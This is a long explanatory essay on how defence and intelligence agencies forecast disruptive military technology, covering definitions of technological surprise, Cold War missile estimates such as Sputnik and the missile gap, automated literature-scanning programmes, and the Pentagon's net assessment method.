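# How national security bureaucracies forecast disruptive technology

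## What are governments trying to forecast, and why do they think they must?

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies try to work out which new technologies could upset a military balance, and roughly when. The United States has kept permanent offices for this since the early Cold War, and Britain, Singapore, NATO, China and the Soviet Union built their own. Some of these offices study what a rival is building. Others compare two militaries over decades, search journals and markets for early signs of change, or describe several possible futures so that planners can test their plans against them. The technologies they study have included guided bombs, the internet and cheap drones, and now include advanced artificial intelligence.

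Officials describe what they are looking for with two terms, "disruptive technology" and "technological surprise", and use both loosely.

### Disruptive technology

The first term comes from business schools. Bower and Christensen (1995), in *Disruptive Technologies*, asked why leading companies so often fall behind when technologies or markets change. IBM dominated mainframe computers but was years late to the minicomputer, a much simpler machine. Christensen's explanation was that a new product often starts out worse on the measures a leading firm's best customers care about, so the firm sensibly doesn't pursue it. But products tend to improve faster than customers' needs grow, as Christensen and co-authors put it in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth*, so the poor substitute becomes good enough, and by then a newcomer owns the market. The leading firm usually knew about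 the technology but misjudged how much it would improve.

Defence writers kept the word "disruptive" but dropped most of the mechanism it originally described. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a National Research Council study for the Pentagon, recounts how the 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review (the Pentagon's four-yearly review of strategy and forces) listed four kinds of challenge an enemy might pose: traditional, irregular, catastrophic and disruptive. The review's examples of disruptive challenges included a cyberattack and an attack on satellites, neither of which requires a technology that started out as a cheap, inferior product. The study defines a disruptive technology as one that "triggers sudden and unexpected effects".

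Under that definition, a technology stops being disruptive once a ministry foresees its effects, because they are no longer unexpected. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which set up the European Defence Fund, avoids this problem by defining a disruptive technology by its effect, as one that radically changes the conduct of defence, for instance by replacing existing technologies or "rendering them obsolete". The regulation reserves between 4 and 8 per cent of the €9.45 billion fund for such technologies, or roughly €380 million to €760 million over 2021–2027. Officials therefore have to decide which proposals qualify years before anybody can see what became obsolete.

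Christensen, Raynor and McDonald argued in 2015 that calling any shake-up of an industry disruptive was "much too broad a usage". They had a point, since the broad sense loses the original idea's practical warning to watch things that seem unimportant. But no defence ministry can accept the narrow sense, because it would leave out the atomic bomb. A workable definition that draws on both senses is a technology that makes an established way of fighting or defending much less effective, often after looking marginal at first.

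The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, opens with the fall of Fort Pulaski, near Savannah, in April 1862. The fort's Confederate commander refused to surrender because he believed the Union batteries on Tybee Island were too far away to hurt him. But the Union had brought new rifled guns, and the supposedly impregnable fort surrendered after about a day of bombardment. The US Army had been interested in rifled guns since 1859, so the commander's mistake had little to do with secrecy.

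### Technological surprise

The same National Academies committee defines surprise as "a mismatch between what is expected and what is experienced". Technological surprise is therefore a gap between what an organisation expected of a technology, or of an adversary's use of it, and what happened. Surprise defined this way depends on the observer as much as on the technology, so the same weapon can surprise one government and not another.

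The committee borrowed a list of four types of surprise from the Defense Warning Office, a unit of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency: a scientific breakthrough, the disclosure of secret progress, development faster than anyone expected, and a new use for existing tools. Sorting surprises by which expectation failed is more useful for judging forecasts.

A forecast may be about invention. German commanders in the Second World War trusted their Enigma cipher machine and did not know that British codebreakers had built a machine, the Bombe, to help defeat it. Britain kept the Bombe secret until the 1970s.

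A forecast may be about when a technology will arrive. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) recalls that Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union flew one in 1957.

Forecasts of how equipment will be used can fail even when all sides have it. In 1940 the German army had none of the heavy tanks that later made it famous, but it massed the tanks it did have, with mechanised infantry and air support, at weak points in the French line. Forecasts also influenced the use of chaff, the metal strips that confuse radar. German scientists had tested something similar, but their superiors shelved it for fear that the British would learn the technique. The British had it anyway and used it over Germany.

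The Defense Warning Office's list has no separate entry for scale, but it should. The National Research Council committee observed that many technologies become disruptive without any new engineering, just by crossing a threshold of price or performance. Some technologies also spread far more easily than others. A new encryption code only has to be copied, whereas making advanced chips requires very expensive factories. Ukraine's small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, surprised Russia and the United States partly because there were so many of them.

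Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. British radar in 1940 fits better under use than under timing. Germany had good radar by then, and Britain's advantage lay largely in the telephone lines and control rooms that turned radar reports into orders for fighter pilots. The National Academies committee classifies it under timing, on the ground that British sets were ahead of German ones. The categories still matter because each kind of surprise leaves different evidence beforehand. Inventions appear in scientific papers, if anywhere. Evidence of timing appears in test ranges and budgets, evidence of use in exercises and doctrine, and evidence of scale in prices and factory output. An agency that collects only one kind of evidence will miss the other kinds of surprise.

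People have long disagreed about whether good intelligence collection can prevent surprise altogether. Michael Handel, a scholar of naval strategy, wrote in 1987 that good intelligence work can avert technological surprise, though not surprise attacks. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls this the "revisionist" school. The "orthodox" school holds that people are fallible and some surprise is unavoidable. The National Academies committee sided with the orthodox school, partly because the amount of information to sift has become nearly unmanageable. It added that measures that might prevent a surprise also reduce the harm from one that still occurs, which makes the dispute less important in practice.

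### Why the budget is already a forecast

Most large weapons take too long to develop for a ministry to give up on prediction and simply react. According to Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army's research laboratory, a major American programme commonly needs about two decades to go from concept to first operational service, after ten or more years of basic science. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the average time to deliver a capability at over 12 years. Kott's figure is longer because he starts counting earlier, at the concept. GAO expects its average to rise, since several programmes have postponed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates.

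By Kott's figures, a weapon that begins as a concept in 2026 reaches troops around 2046, and basic research funded this year matters for the 2050s. Whoever approves the budget is therefore guessing about the 2040s, even if nobody writes the guess down. Weapons also stay in service for a long time. GAO's 2026 review includes a programme to put new engines on the B-52, a bomber that first flew in 1952.

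Stealth aircraft took 21 years to go from published theory to squadron service, even though the US programme was small and moved quickly by Pentagon standards. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published the underlying work on how edges scatter radio waves. In the 1970s the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began a secret programme to build an aircraft that Soviet radar could not easily find. The resulting F-117 entered service in 1983 and had its first large test in the 1991 Gulf War. Its sponsors in the 1970s were betting that radar-guided air defence would still matter in the 1990s. They were right, though the aircraft ended up facing Iraq's defences rather than the Soviet Union's.

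Buying faster reduces how far ahead a ministry must forecast for drones or software, but it helps much less with submarines. Since 2018 the Pentagon has had a fast-track route meant to finish within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Nine that began with several such technologies have made limited progress in maturing them. Fast purchasing depends on slower work done earlier. Ukrainian units could strap explosives to commercial drones within weeks, but the motors, radios and control software came from separate lines of research that went back many years. The National Academies committee makes the related point that buying off the shelf works where civilian customers want much the same product, and many defence technologies have only one buyer.

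### Four kinds of statement about the future

Officials, and journalists more often, mix up forecasts, scenarios, estimates and assessments. Swarms of armed drones can illustrate all four.

A **forecast** is a claim that can turn out wrong. Kott and a co-author collected published predictions from the 1990s about the year 2020. One was that swarms of armed unmanned aircraft, or loitering munitions (which circle until they find a target), would be able to destroy many ground targets.

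The other three examples are made up. An **intelligence estimate** is about a particular rival and comes with a level of confidence. Analysts might judge, with moderate confidence, that country A has two factories producing loitering munitions and will probably be able to launch 500 at once by 2029. A **scenario** describes one possible future in enough detail to test a plan. For example, in 2038 a small state with no air force sends 20,000 drones at an armoured division while it unloads in port. Planners use the scenario to work out what the division would do, without claiming that the attack will happen. An **assessment**, in the sense used here, compares both sides over time. Country A can add a drone for a few thousand dollars while country B spends a hundred times as much to shoot one down, but B's troops are better at jamming. The balance moves towards A unless B finds a cheaper defence.

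The most common error is to mistake one kind of forecast for another. A minister who treats the 2038 scenario as a prediction will either panic or, when 2038 passes without the events it describes, conclude that the planners were incompetent.

### Four approaches

Governments have organised the work in four main ways. The horizons below are typical ones, and individual offices depart from them.

| | Question asked | Inputs | Product | Customer | Horizon | Example |
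|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology intelligence** | What is a rival researching, testing and fielding? | Intercepts, imagery, captured equipment, scientific papers | Estimates with confidence levels | Commanders, weapons designers, ministers | Now to about 10 years | US Defense Warning Office |
| **Net assessment** | How do two rivals compare, and which way is the balance moving? | Weapons, doctrine, organisation, costs, war games | Long, mostly classified studies | The defence secretary | 20–30 years | US Office of Net Assessment |
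| **Horizon scanning** | What early signs of change are we missing? | Journals, patents, markets, expert surveys | Short notes and ranked lists | Policy officials across government | 5–20 years, sometimes more | UK Horizon Scanning Centre |
| **Scenario-planning mandates** | Would our plans survive several different futures? | Trends, uncertainties, workshops | Sets of scenarios, and plans tested on them | Planners and budget officials | 10–30 years | Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures |

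The rows differ most in who asked for the work. Net assessment had a single reader, the US defence secretary. The US office began in 1973, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes its task as giving the secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including where each side had the advantage. Its present status is slightly unclear, because the Department of Defense (2026) lists it as disestablished on 13 March 2025, while Defense One (2026) describes it as "temporarily closed".

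Forecasters use the same techniques across the rows of the table. The National Research Council committee sorted these techniques into expert judgement, extrapolation of trends, models, and scenarios or simulations, and found no single best one. It warned that any method based only on past data will tend to predict gradual change. Averaging expert opinion has a similar weakness, because disruptive technologies are often those that few experts expected to mature when they did.

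### Creating surprise instead

An alternative to all four approaches is to create the surprises. The United States founded DARPA, originally called ARPA, in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. The agency describes its purpose as ensuring that the United States would from then on initiate strategic technological surprises and never again be the victim of one. Stealth technology is the standard example of success, though the theory behind it came from Moscow.

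One argument for this strategy is that governments should not rely on forecasts. Handel drew this argument from the chaff episode. Because science is open to both sides, a government does better to assume that the enemy knows as much as it does, and build, than to hold back and hope that the enemy doesn't. Building also shows what is possible, which reading about a rival's laboratories cannot do. But governments still need forecasts to choose which projects to fund, and a surprise weapon is useful only if the defences it was meant to defeat are still in use when it arrives. A surprise weapon also shows the other side that the technology works.

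### How to tell whether a forecast was any good

The National Research Council committee held that forecasters' success depends on the value of their insights, not on how many of their predictions are accurate, and that a useful forecast leads to effective action in the present. The second claim is right, but the first sets too low a standard, because almost any document contains an insight that somebody will call valuable.

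A stricter check is whether a forecast named the technology, gave the timing, described the military effect and was followed by a decision. The 1990s prediction about drone swarms meets the first three criteria, since it named the technology, gave a date of 2020 and described an effect on ground targets. Evidence for the fourth has to come from budgets and orders, and many good forecasts fail on it. A forecast that fails on one criterion can still be useful. For example, a ministry that has the effect right but the date wrong by five years may still buy the right things.

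The well-known historical surprises are a selected sample. The National Academies committee says it chose its examples because they are well studied and raise no secrecy problems. Historians write about Enigma and the panzer divisions, but few write about a weapon that worried an intelligence service for ten years and never worked, or a change that planners foresaw and handled quietly. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often forecasters fail.

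Secrecy also makes these forecasts hard to judge, because governments classify most net assessments and keep most intelligence estimates secret for decades. The hidden record may be better than the public one, since failures often lead to inquiries while correct warnings can stay secret. But classification also keeps bad forecasts from readers who would have spotted the mistakes, and outsiders cannot know which effect is larger.

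## How do technology intelligence units work out what a rival is building?

The United States has declassified many of its Cold War estimates of Soviet missiles and some of the internal arguments over them. Outsiders can therefore trace how analysts got from the first question to the final estimate, and check whether the estimate was accurate.

### From a question to an estimate

The work starts with a question from a decision-maker. In the late 1950s, American planners wanted to know how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would have in a given year, because a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their open airfields.

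*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, describes how slowly the agencies collected evidence on Soviet missiles. Soviet security kept foreigners out of most of the country, so the first clues came from émigrés and from people returning from work on Soviet rockets. Their information was usually out of date, but the agencies used it to decide where to point their instruments. A large radar in Turkey tracked flights from the test range at Kapustin Yar, north of the Caspian Sea, and listening posts intercepted telemetry, the radio measurements that a test missile sends back to its designers. On 5 August 1957, a U-2 spy plane searching along a railway line in Kazakhstan photographed a second range, Tyuratam, in the distance. Another U-2 flew directly over it later that month.

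Analysts also look for traces that appear before any test. From 1948 the CIA had a formal duty to track the careers of Soviet scientists, in the hope that their movements would hint at new projects. Purchases of unusual alloys, a burst of hiring in one speciality, or a halt in publishing can also be hints. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

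Engineers then reconstruct what the weapon can do. Radar and telemetry can reveal a ballistic missile's speed when its engines cut out, which mostly determines its range. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's board of estimates, dictated a briefing note, preserved in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He was confident about the Soviet missile's range, shape, propulsion and guidance, and thought the agency could estimate its accuracy, reliability and warhead power within tolerable error. The CIA had consulted about 40 outside missile specialists in 1958–59 to check this kind of reasoning.

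A captured weapon is better evidence than a photograph. Western analysts who saw pictures of the Soviet MiG-25 inferred from its large wings that it was agile. In September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected by flying one to Japan, and American specialists who took it apart found a heavy airframe made largely of steel. The plane was very fast in a straight line but turned poorly.

Estimating numbers and dates is much harder. Kent called the evidence on Soviet production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no figures, but he thought the threat too serious for the agency to stay silent.

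The last step is to state how sure the analysts are. American agencies issued a joint text, and any agency that disagreed could record its dissent in a footnote. On ICBMs, the Air Force often argued for a higher estimate and the Army for a lower one. These footnotes show readers where the agencies disagree, but they can't reveal an assumption that all the agencies share.

### The institutions

Britain set up the best-known early unit during the Second World War under R. V. Jones, a physicist in his twenties. According to HistoryNet, Jones stunned an Air Ministry meeting on German radar on 12 June 1940 with a report of a German breakthrough, which turned out to be radio beams that guided bombers to their targets. His evidence was a decrypted message, remarks by prisoners and a captured bomber. When a prisoner boasted that the British would never find the equipment, Jones thought he meant that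 the Germans had hidden it inside something ordinary, but the man meant that nobody would guess its purpose. Jones also mistook two separate German beam systems for one. Both errors led him towards the bomber's standard landing receiver, which proved far more sensitive than landing required. On 21 June a British aircraft searched for the beams and found them.

Jones was lucky, but he had also chosen a claim that one flight could check. Most questions about a rival's future weapons cannot be settled that way. The story also calls for some caution, because *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence* (Goodchild, 2013) argues that the history of the subject has relied almost entirely on Jones's own memories.

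The United States divided the work between the CIA and the armed services. The CIA opened its Office of Scientific Intelligence around the start of 1949, but National Security Council directives limited the agency to scientific and economic subjects and left military intelligence to the services. An Air Force centre in Ohio, now the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, studied aircraft and missiles. The Army's equivalent, now the National Ground Intelligence Center in Virginia, studies tanks, guns and other ground equipment. This arrangement puts analysts of foreign weapons close to the people who must defeat them. It also lets a service estimate the threat that justifies its own budget. Bird and Bird found the worst exaggerations of Soviet strength in the service that stood to gain most from them.

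In October 2021 the CIA's director, William Burns, created a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, which covers emerging technologies along with economic security, climate and global health. Most earlier units watched a particular country's weapons, so organising a centre around technology is a real change. The 2026 US threat assessment also has a separate section on technology. There is no public record yet for judging the new centre's forecasts.

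### Collecting in order to copy

The Soviet Union and China built large collection systems to supply their own weapons designers and factories, whereas American analysts study foreign missiles so that commanders can prepare for them. The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons production, gathered requests from designers and factories for particular Western documents, components and machine tools, and passed them to the KGB and military intelligence. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents from this system. The documents showed what Soviet designers wanted and, by implication, what they could not yet make.

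China has relied more on published material, alongside covert collection. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, founded in 1956, and sister institutes in ministries, provinces and the armed forces collect and index foreign journals, patents and technical standards for Chinese researchers. The Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence", and much of the work is like that of a very large technical library.

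Intelligence systems that collect foreign technology for copying have a check that American estimators lacked, because a copy either works or doesn't. Their weakness in forecasting is that engineers mostly ask for things that somebody else has already built. In the late 1960s, for example, Soviet planners decided to model a family of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and so committed much of their industry to following an American design.

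### Sputnik, 1957

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and American newspapers called it an intelligence failure. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, reconstructs the warnings from dated documents, which mostly support the agency.

In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an assistant to the CIA's director, wrote that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years, and he urged the United States to launch first for prestige. In December 1955 the intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the Office of Scientific Intelligence moved the date to late 1956 or early 1957, provided Moscow spared no cost. In March 1957 the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets could do it that year.

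Analysts never worked out the day or month in which the Soviet Union would launch Sputnik. In April 1957 they saw signs of an approaching launch, which could have been a satellite or a missile test. They had earlier guessed that the satellite would launch from Kapustin Yar, but it launched from Tyuratam. In July the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin to estimate a probability. That month a Soviet scientist reportedly promised a launch in September or October. Another said at the end of September, days before the launch, that the satellite was still being tested.

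In a 1958 review, the CIA distinguished between estimating a rival's abilities and predicting its actions. The agency had correctly judged that the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957, but it admitted that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite."

National Security Archive (2020), an account by a Washington research group, is harsher. It says American intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including Sputnik. That goes too far on Sputnik, since the agencies correctly forecast the year of its launch. The criticism is fairer on the ICBM. Days after Moscow announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957, the CIA's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny the test to a congressional committee.

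The satellite warnings included the technology, the approximate date and the effect, a blow to American prestige. President Eisenhower then approved a satellite programme in May 1955. The warnings had stressed speed, but his administration chose the Navy laboratory's Vanguard rocket, which was still partly in development, over an Army proposal that promised to be ready a year sooner. Eisenhower wanted a scientific project that would not slow the military's missiles, and he did not regard the satellite programme as a race.

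The public knew none of this. The CIA had told a few senior members of Congress, but its records of eight briefings to two congressional committees in 1956–57 do not mention the satellite estimate. Sputnik was therefore a technological surprise to the public but hardly to the president.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

After Sputnik, the agencies made the opposite error. The table gives their successive estimates of Soviet ICBMs. The 1957 figure is for missiles, while the 1960 and 1961 figures are for missiles on launchers or operational launchers.

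| Date of estimate | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500, by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | None | None shown |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 185 in mid-1961, 640 in mid-1963 |
| September 1961 | 10–25, as the current strength | 75–125 | About 50 in mid-1961, about 250 in mid-1963 |

Even the figure of 10 to 25 was somewhat high, according to the CIA's history. The number usually given today is four, so the February 1960 estimate was too high by a factor of at least 35.

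The agencies had no good evidence of missile production or deployment, so they reasoned from what Soviet leaders would want. In the February 1960 estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, analysts calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very sure of crippling American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They saw no sign of a crash programme on that scale, and settled on 140 to 200 as enough for what they called a substantial deterrent and pre-emptive capability. Every agency on the board agreed that more than 200 was unlikely.

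American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Moscow had chosen to deploy only a few of its first ICBMs, which were powerful but very cumbersome, and to press on with a better design. Tests showed almost no sign of this decision. It was sensible to infer from the successful flights that the missile was ready for mass deployment, but the flights did not show how awkward it would be to build and operate in quantity.

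The shock of Sputnik and earlier Soviet progress with shorter-range missiles also pushed the figure up, according to the CIA's history. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and an internal CIA history reprinted by Bird and Bird records that agency analysts accepted the claim as fact that June. Analysts also reasoned that failing to find launch sites did not prove that none existed. This was correct, but it meant that no evidence could have brought the figure down. In another estimate from the period, the agencies called their figures for later years "highly tentative", but this had little effect once politicians were comparing forecasts of Soviet forces with American plans.

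British analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence but estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately, which suggests that assumptions caused much of the error. However, they did relatively poorly on medium-range missiles for most of the period, so their assumptions were not reliably better.

American analysts corrected the error once they could see more of the Soviet Union. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By mid-1961 interpreters could compare suspected sites with known installations at the test ranges, and they found that most were not missile bases. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the September 1961 estimate available from the Office of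 the Historian, claimed good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

The forecast for mid-1963 shows how the method had changed. The figures were still guesses, but analysts now started from construction that interpreters could see and count. For the high estimate, they assumed that the Soviets had 25 launchers, were building eight complexes of eight launchers each, and would start four more complexes by the end of the year. That gives 25 + (12 × 8) = 121, which they rounded to 125. The low estimate was 10 + (8 × 8) = 74, rounded to 75.

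The same estimate confirmed an earlier American figure of about 250 to 300 operational launchers for medium-range missiles aimed mostly at Europe. Analysts had wrongly thought those units were mobile, but their count was about right, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the ICBM error.

The wrong estimate probably shaped policy more than the right one. In response to the Soviet successes of 1957, American officials started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the missile gap favoured the United States.

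### Automating the search

Analysts can't read everything that scientists publish. IARPA (2011), the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, announced a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition) to develop software that would spot emerging technologies in papers and patents. IARPA also ran forecasting tournaments, in which people made the predictions.

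FUSE ran from 2011 to 2017 and aimed to forecast two to five years ahead using English and Chinese texts. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), one of whom was the programme's founding manager, recall in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* that the hardest problem was defining success. Teams tried comparing the software's rankings with expert opinion and with how often researchers later used a term. Growth rates based on very small counts were unstable, and data from after the forecast date kept leaking into the training data.

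After consulting likely users, the programme settled on a minimum standard. At least a third of the terms the software flagged should become prominent, and it should flag at least half of all the terms that did. Software that flagged 30 terms, 10 of which became prominent, and missed another 10 would just meet this standard. Its score, the hits divided by the total of hits, false alarms and misses, would be 10/40, or 25 per cent. Klavans and colleagues compare this with three-day forecasts of extreme weather, which commonly score a little lower.

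*Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features* (McKeown, Daume and colleagues, 2016), a FUSE-funded study, used papers published up to 2003 to predict how prominent each of 5,923 technical terms would be in 2004–2007. Using 3.8 million full articles and 48 million bibliographic records, its best system reached a correlation of about 0.4 with the actual result for 2007, which accounts for roughly 15 per cent of the variation between terms. The text of the articles was more informative than authorship and citation data. The system correctly predicted that "microRNA" would rise.

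Klavans and colleagues later tried a different method on about 100,000 clusters of related papers, each representing a research community. They predicted which clusters would increase their share of world publications by more than 8 per cent a year over three years. The most useful predictors were whether a cluster was at its peak and how recent its papers were. The method met the FUSE standard in six of nine fields. In computing, 43 per cent of the flagged clusters grew that fast, compared with about 5 per cent of all computing clusters.

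Some of the conditions favoured the method. Across all clusters it never reached 25 per cent in any year, and it passed only after the team excluded clusters with fewer than 20 papers. This removed many new subjects, which are the ones a warning office most wants to find early. The team also based the length of the flagged list on the number of clusters that actually grew, which a forecaster would not know.

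Patent data can also mislead forecasters. In *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026) studied 201,710 new pairings of patent categories to test whether facts from a pairing's first year could predict how inventors would reuse it over two decades. Their model scored 0.914 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But the calendar year alone scored 0.874, so most of the model's apparent predictive ability came from knowing when the technology appeared.

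These tools can usefully shorten an overloaded analyst's reading list, but they are much further from warning of a disruptive technology. A flagged cluster provides two parts of the four-part test, a subject and a rough date, but someone else must supply the military effect and the decision. The 2018 forecasts for artificial intelligence ranked generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing realistic images, first. Word embedding, an ancestor of today's language models, ranked tenth.

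### What the approach misses

Technology intelligence units can find a rival's programmes much more easily than they can work out what the rival will do with them. Telemetry can reveal how far a missile flies, but not whether the rival will decide to build four or 400. Bobby W. (2019), a CIA analyst, recalls in *The Limits of Prediction* a senior colleague who said that he could sit in a foreign cabinet meeting and still not know what the country would do. Bobby W. adds that analysts are good at extending existing trends but bad at predicting whether and when a trend will break, and that their accuracy falls sharply beyond a few years. Major American weapons take more than a decade on average to deliver, so technology intelligence is least reliable over the period that matters most to the people who buy them.

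The approach is also weak on commercial technology. Agencies know how to look for the test ranges, design bureaus and secret budgets of a state weapons programme. A cheap quadcopter's price and flight range are public, but it is hard to predict that soldiers will buy hundreds of thousands of them and tape explosives underneath. A unit that studies foreign weapons may not consider camera drones part of its job until soldiers start using them this way.

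Finally, a government has to decide which countries to watch. The radar in Turkey and the U-2 flights gave good results because Washington had already settled on the Soviet Union as its main rival, and a similar effort against every country would cost too much. Software that scans the world's research papers avoids choosing a country, but Klavans and colleagues warn that their database may underrepresent Chinese-language research, including research on artificial intelligence. And if a government classifies a project from the start, there are no papers to count.

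## How does a net assessment office judge what a technology will change?

Net assessment offices study how a rival will use a new weapon, which technology intelligence units struggle to predict even though they can often establish what the weapon does. Net assessment analysts treat the weapon as part of a long competition between two militaries and ask which side will find it harder or more expensive to counter. The method comes from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and mostly from its first director, Andrew Marshall.

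CNAS traces the office to a 1973 agreement between Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and James Schlesinger, the defence secretary. Marshall had spent more than twenty years at RAND, a research institute that grew out of work for the US Air Force, and had then run a small net assessment group on Kissinger's White House staff. The Department of Defense dates his term as director from 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015, a period spanning eight presidencies. James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, ran the office from May 2015 until March 2025. The office had only two permanent directors in 51 years, which may be why its staff felt little need to write the method down.

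At RAND, Marshall and a colleague, Joseph Loftus, had studied how the Soviet armed forces made decisions. They concluded that habit, along with bargaining among services, ministries and design bureaus, did much to shape Soviet forces. The analysts who overestimated the Soviet missile force in 1960 had instead assumed that a sensible planner was making the decisions.

### The method

A net assessment office starts by choosing a military competition to study. In the 1970s Marshall's staff concentrated on a few, including nuclear forces, the armies facing each other in central Europe, and the American and Soviet navies. They considered technology only as part of one of these competitions. For example, a net assessor would ask whether American carriers could still operate in the Norwegian Sea in fifteen years, and the quality of a new Soviet torpedo would be one part of the answer. Assessing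 the torpedo on its own is a job for technology intelligence.

The analysts then compare the two sides as broadly as they can. In a 1972 memo Marshall listed forces, doctrine, training, logistics, design practices and the way each side buys its weapons. The breadth matters because a count of equipment can point the wrong way. Suppose one air force has 200 fighters and each flies once a day, while the other has 100 whose ground crews can turn them round for three flights a day. The smaller force puts up 300 flights a day against 200. (The numbers are invented, but Marshall's office did take a close interest in how many flights an air force could sustain.)

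Analysts next look for asymmetries, which are lasting differences between the sides in geography, cost, skill or what they fear, and for trends that run over many years. A new technology matters most where it exploits an asymmetry that the rival cannot easily remove. For example, a rival with long borders can copy a radar in a few years but will still have the same borders to defend.

The final assessment describes the balance and identifies remaining uncertainties and emerging problems and opportunities for the defence secretary. It does not recommend how many of anything to buy. Marshall called net assessment "diagnostic", and this restriction protected the office because analysts with no programme to defend have less reason to shade their results, as the Air Force had done with its missile estimates. But the restriction also means that a secretary can agree with an entire assessment and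 change nothing.

Marshall applied the same approach to Soviet military spending, arguing in the mid-1970s that the CIA had badly underestimated its burden on the economy. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate, from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent, mostly because it had misjudged what Soviet weapons cost to make. Marshall thought even that was too low, partly because he suspected that the Soviet economy was smaller than the CIA believed. A country that spends 15 on its forces out of an output of 100 carries a burden of 15 per cent. If its output is really 60, the same spending is a burden of 25 per cent, and the country looks much less able to sustain it.

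### Bombers against Soviet air defence

The best-known example of the method concerns American bombers. Western estimates of forces around 1980 looked roughly like this:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers | about 400 | about 150 |
| Fighters for home air defence | about 300 | about 2,500 |
| Anti-aircraft missile launchers for home defence | almost none | about 10,000 |

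Marshall concluded from the table that American planners should want the Soviet lead in air defence to last, even though a count of weapons alone would suggest that the United States was dangerously behind. The Soviet Union had about 25 launchers for every American bomber, but those launchers could not attack the United States or its allies, and Moscow could not spend the same money on tanks or missiles. Keeping a bomber force was a way to encourage Moscow to continue spending on air defence.

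Several asymmetries made the Soviet Union likely to overspend on air defence. German aircraft had destroyed more than a thousand Soviet planes on the first day of the 1941 invasion, and Soviet leaders remembered it. Air defence was a separate Soviet service that had its own commander and competed for its own share of the budget. The country also had about 60,000 kilometres of border to defend.

The length of the border mattered more once bombers flew low. A ground radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, and its range in kilometres is at most about 4.12 × (√*a* + √*b*), where *a* is the height of the antenna and *b* the height of the aircraft, both in metres. With an antenna 10 metres up, the radar can detect a bomber at 10,000 metres from about 425 kilometres away, but one at 100 metres from only about 54 kilometres. A single line of radars along the whole border, spaced so that their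 circles of coverage just touch, would need about 70 radars against high-flying bombers and about 550 against low-flying ones. Real defences are more complicated, but the calculation shows how a change in flying technique, with hardly any new equipment, could multiply the defender's costs by about eight. American crews began training for low-level attack around 1960. Low flying also raised American costs, since it used more fuel and wore out the B-52's structure.

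The best-supported part of the claim is that American bombers shaped Soviet designs. Between 1950 and 1955 the Soviet Union built two rings of missile sites around Moscow, 56 in all, which were required to stop a raid of about a thousand aircraft. By most accounts, Soviet designers began the MiG-25 fighter with the B-70, an American supersonic bomber, in mind. The United States reduced the B-70 to a research project in 1961, but the Soviet Union still built more than 1,100 MiG-25s. The S-300 missile system and MiG-31 fighter that followed could engage low-flying targets that their predecessors handled badly.

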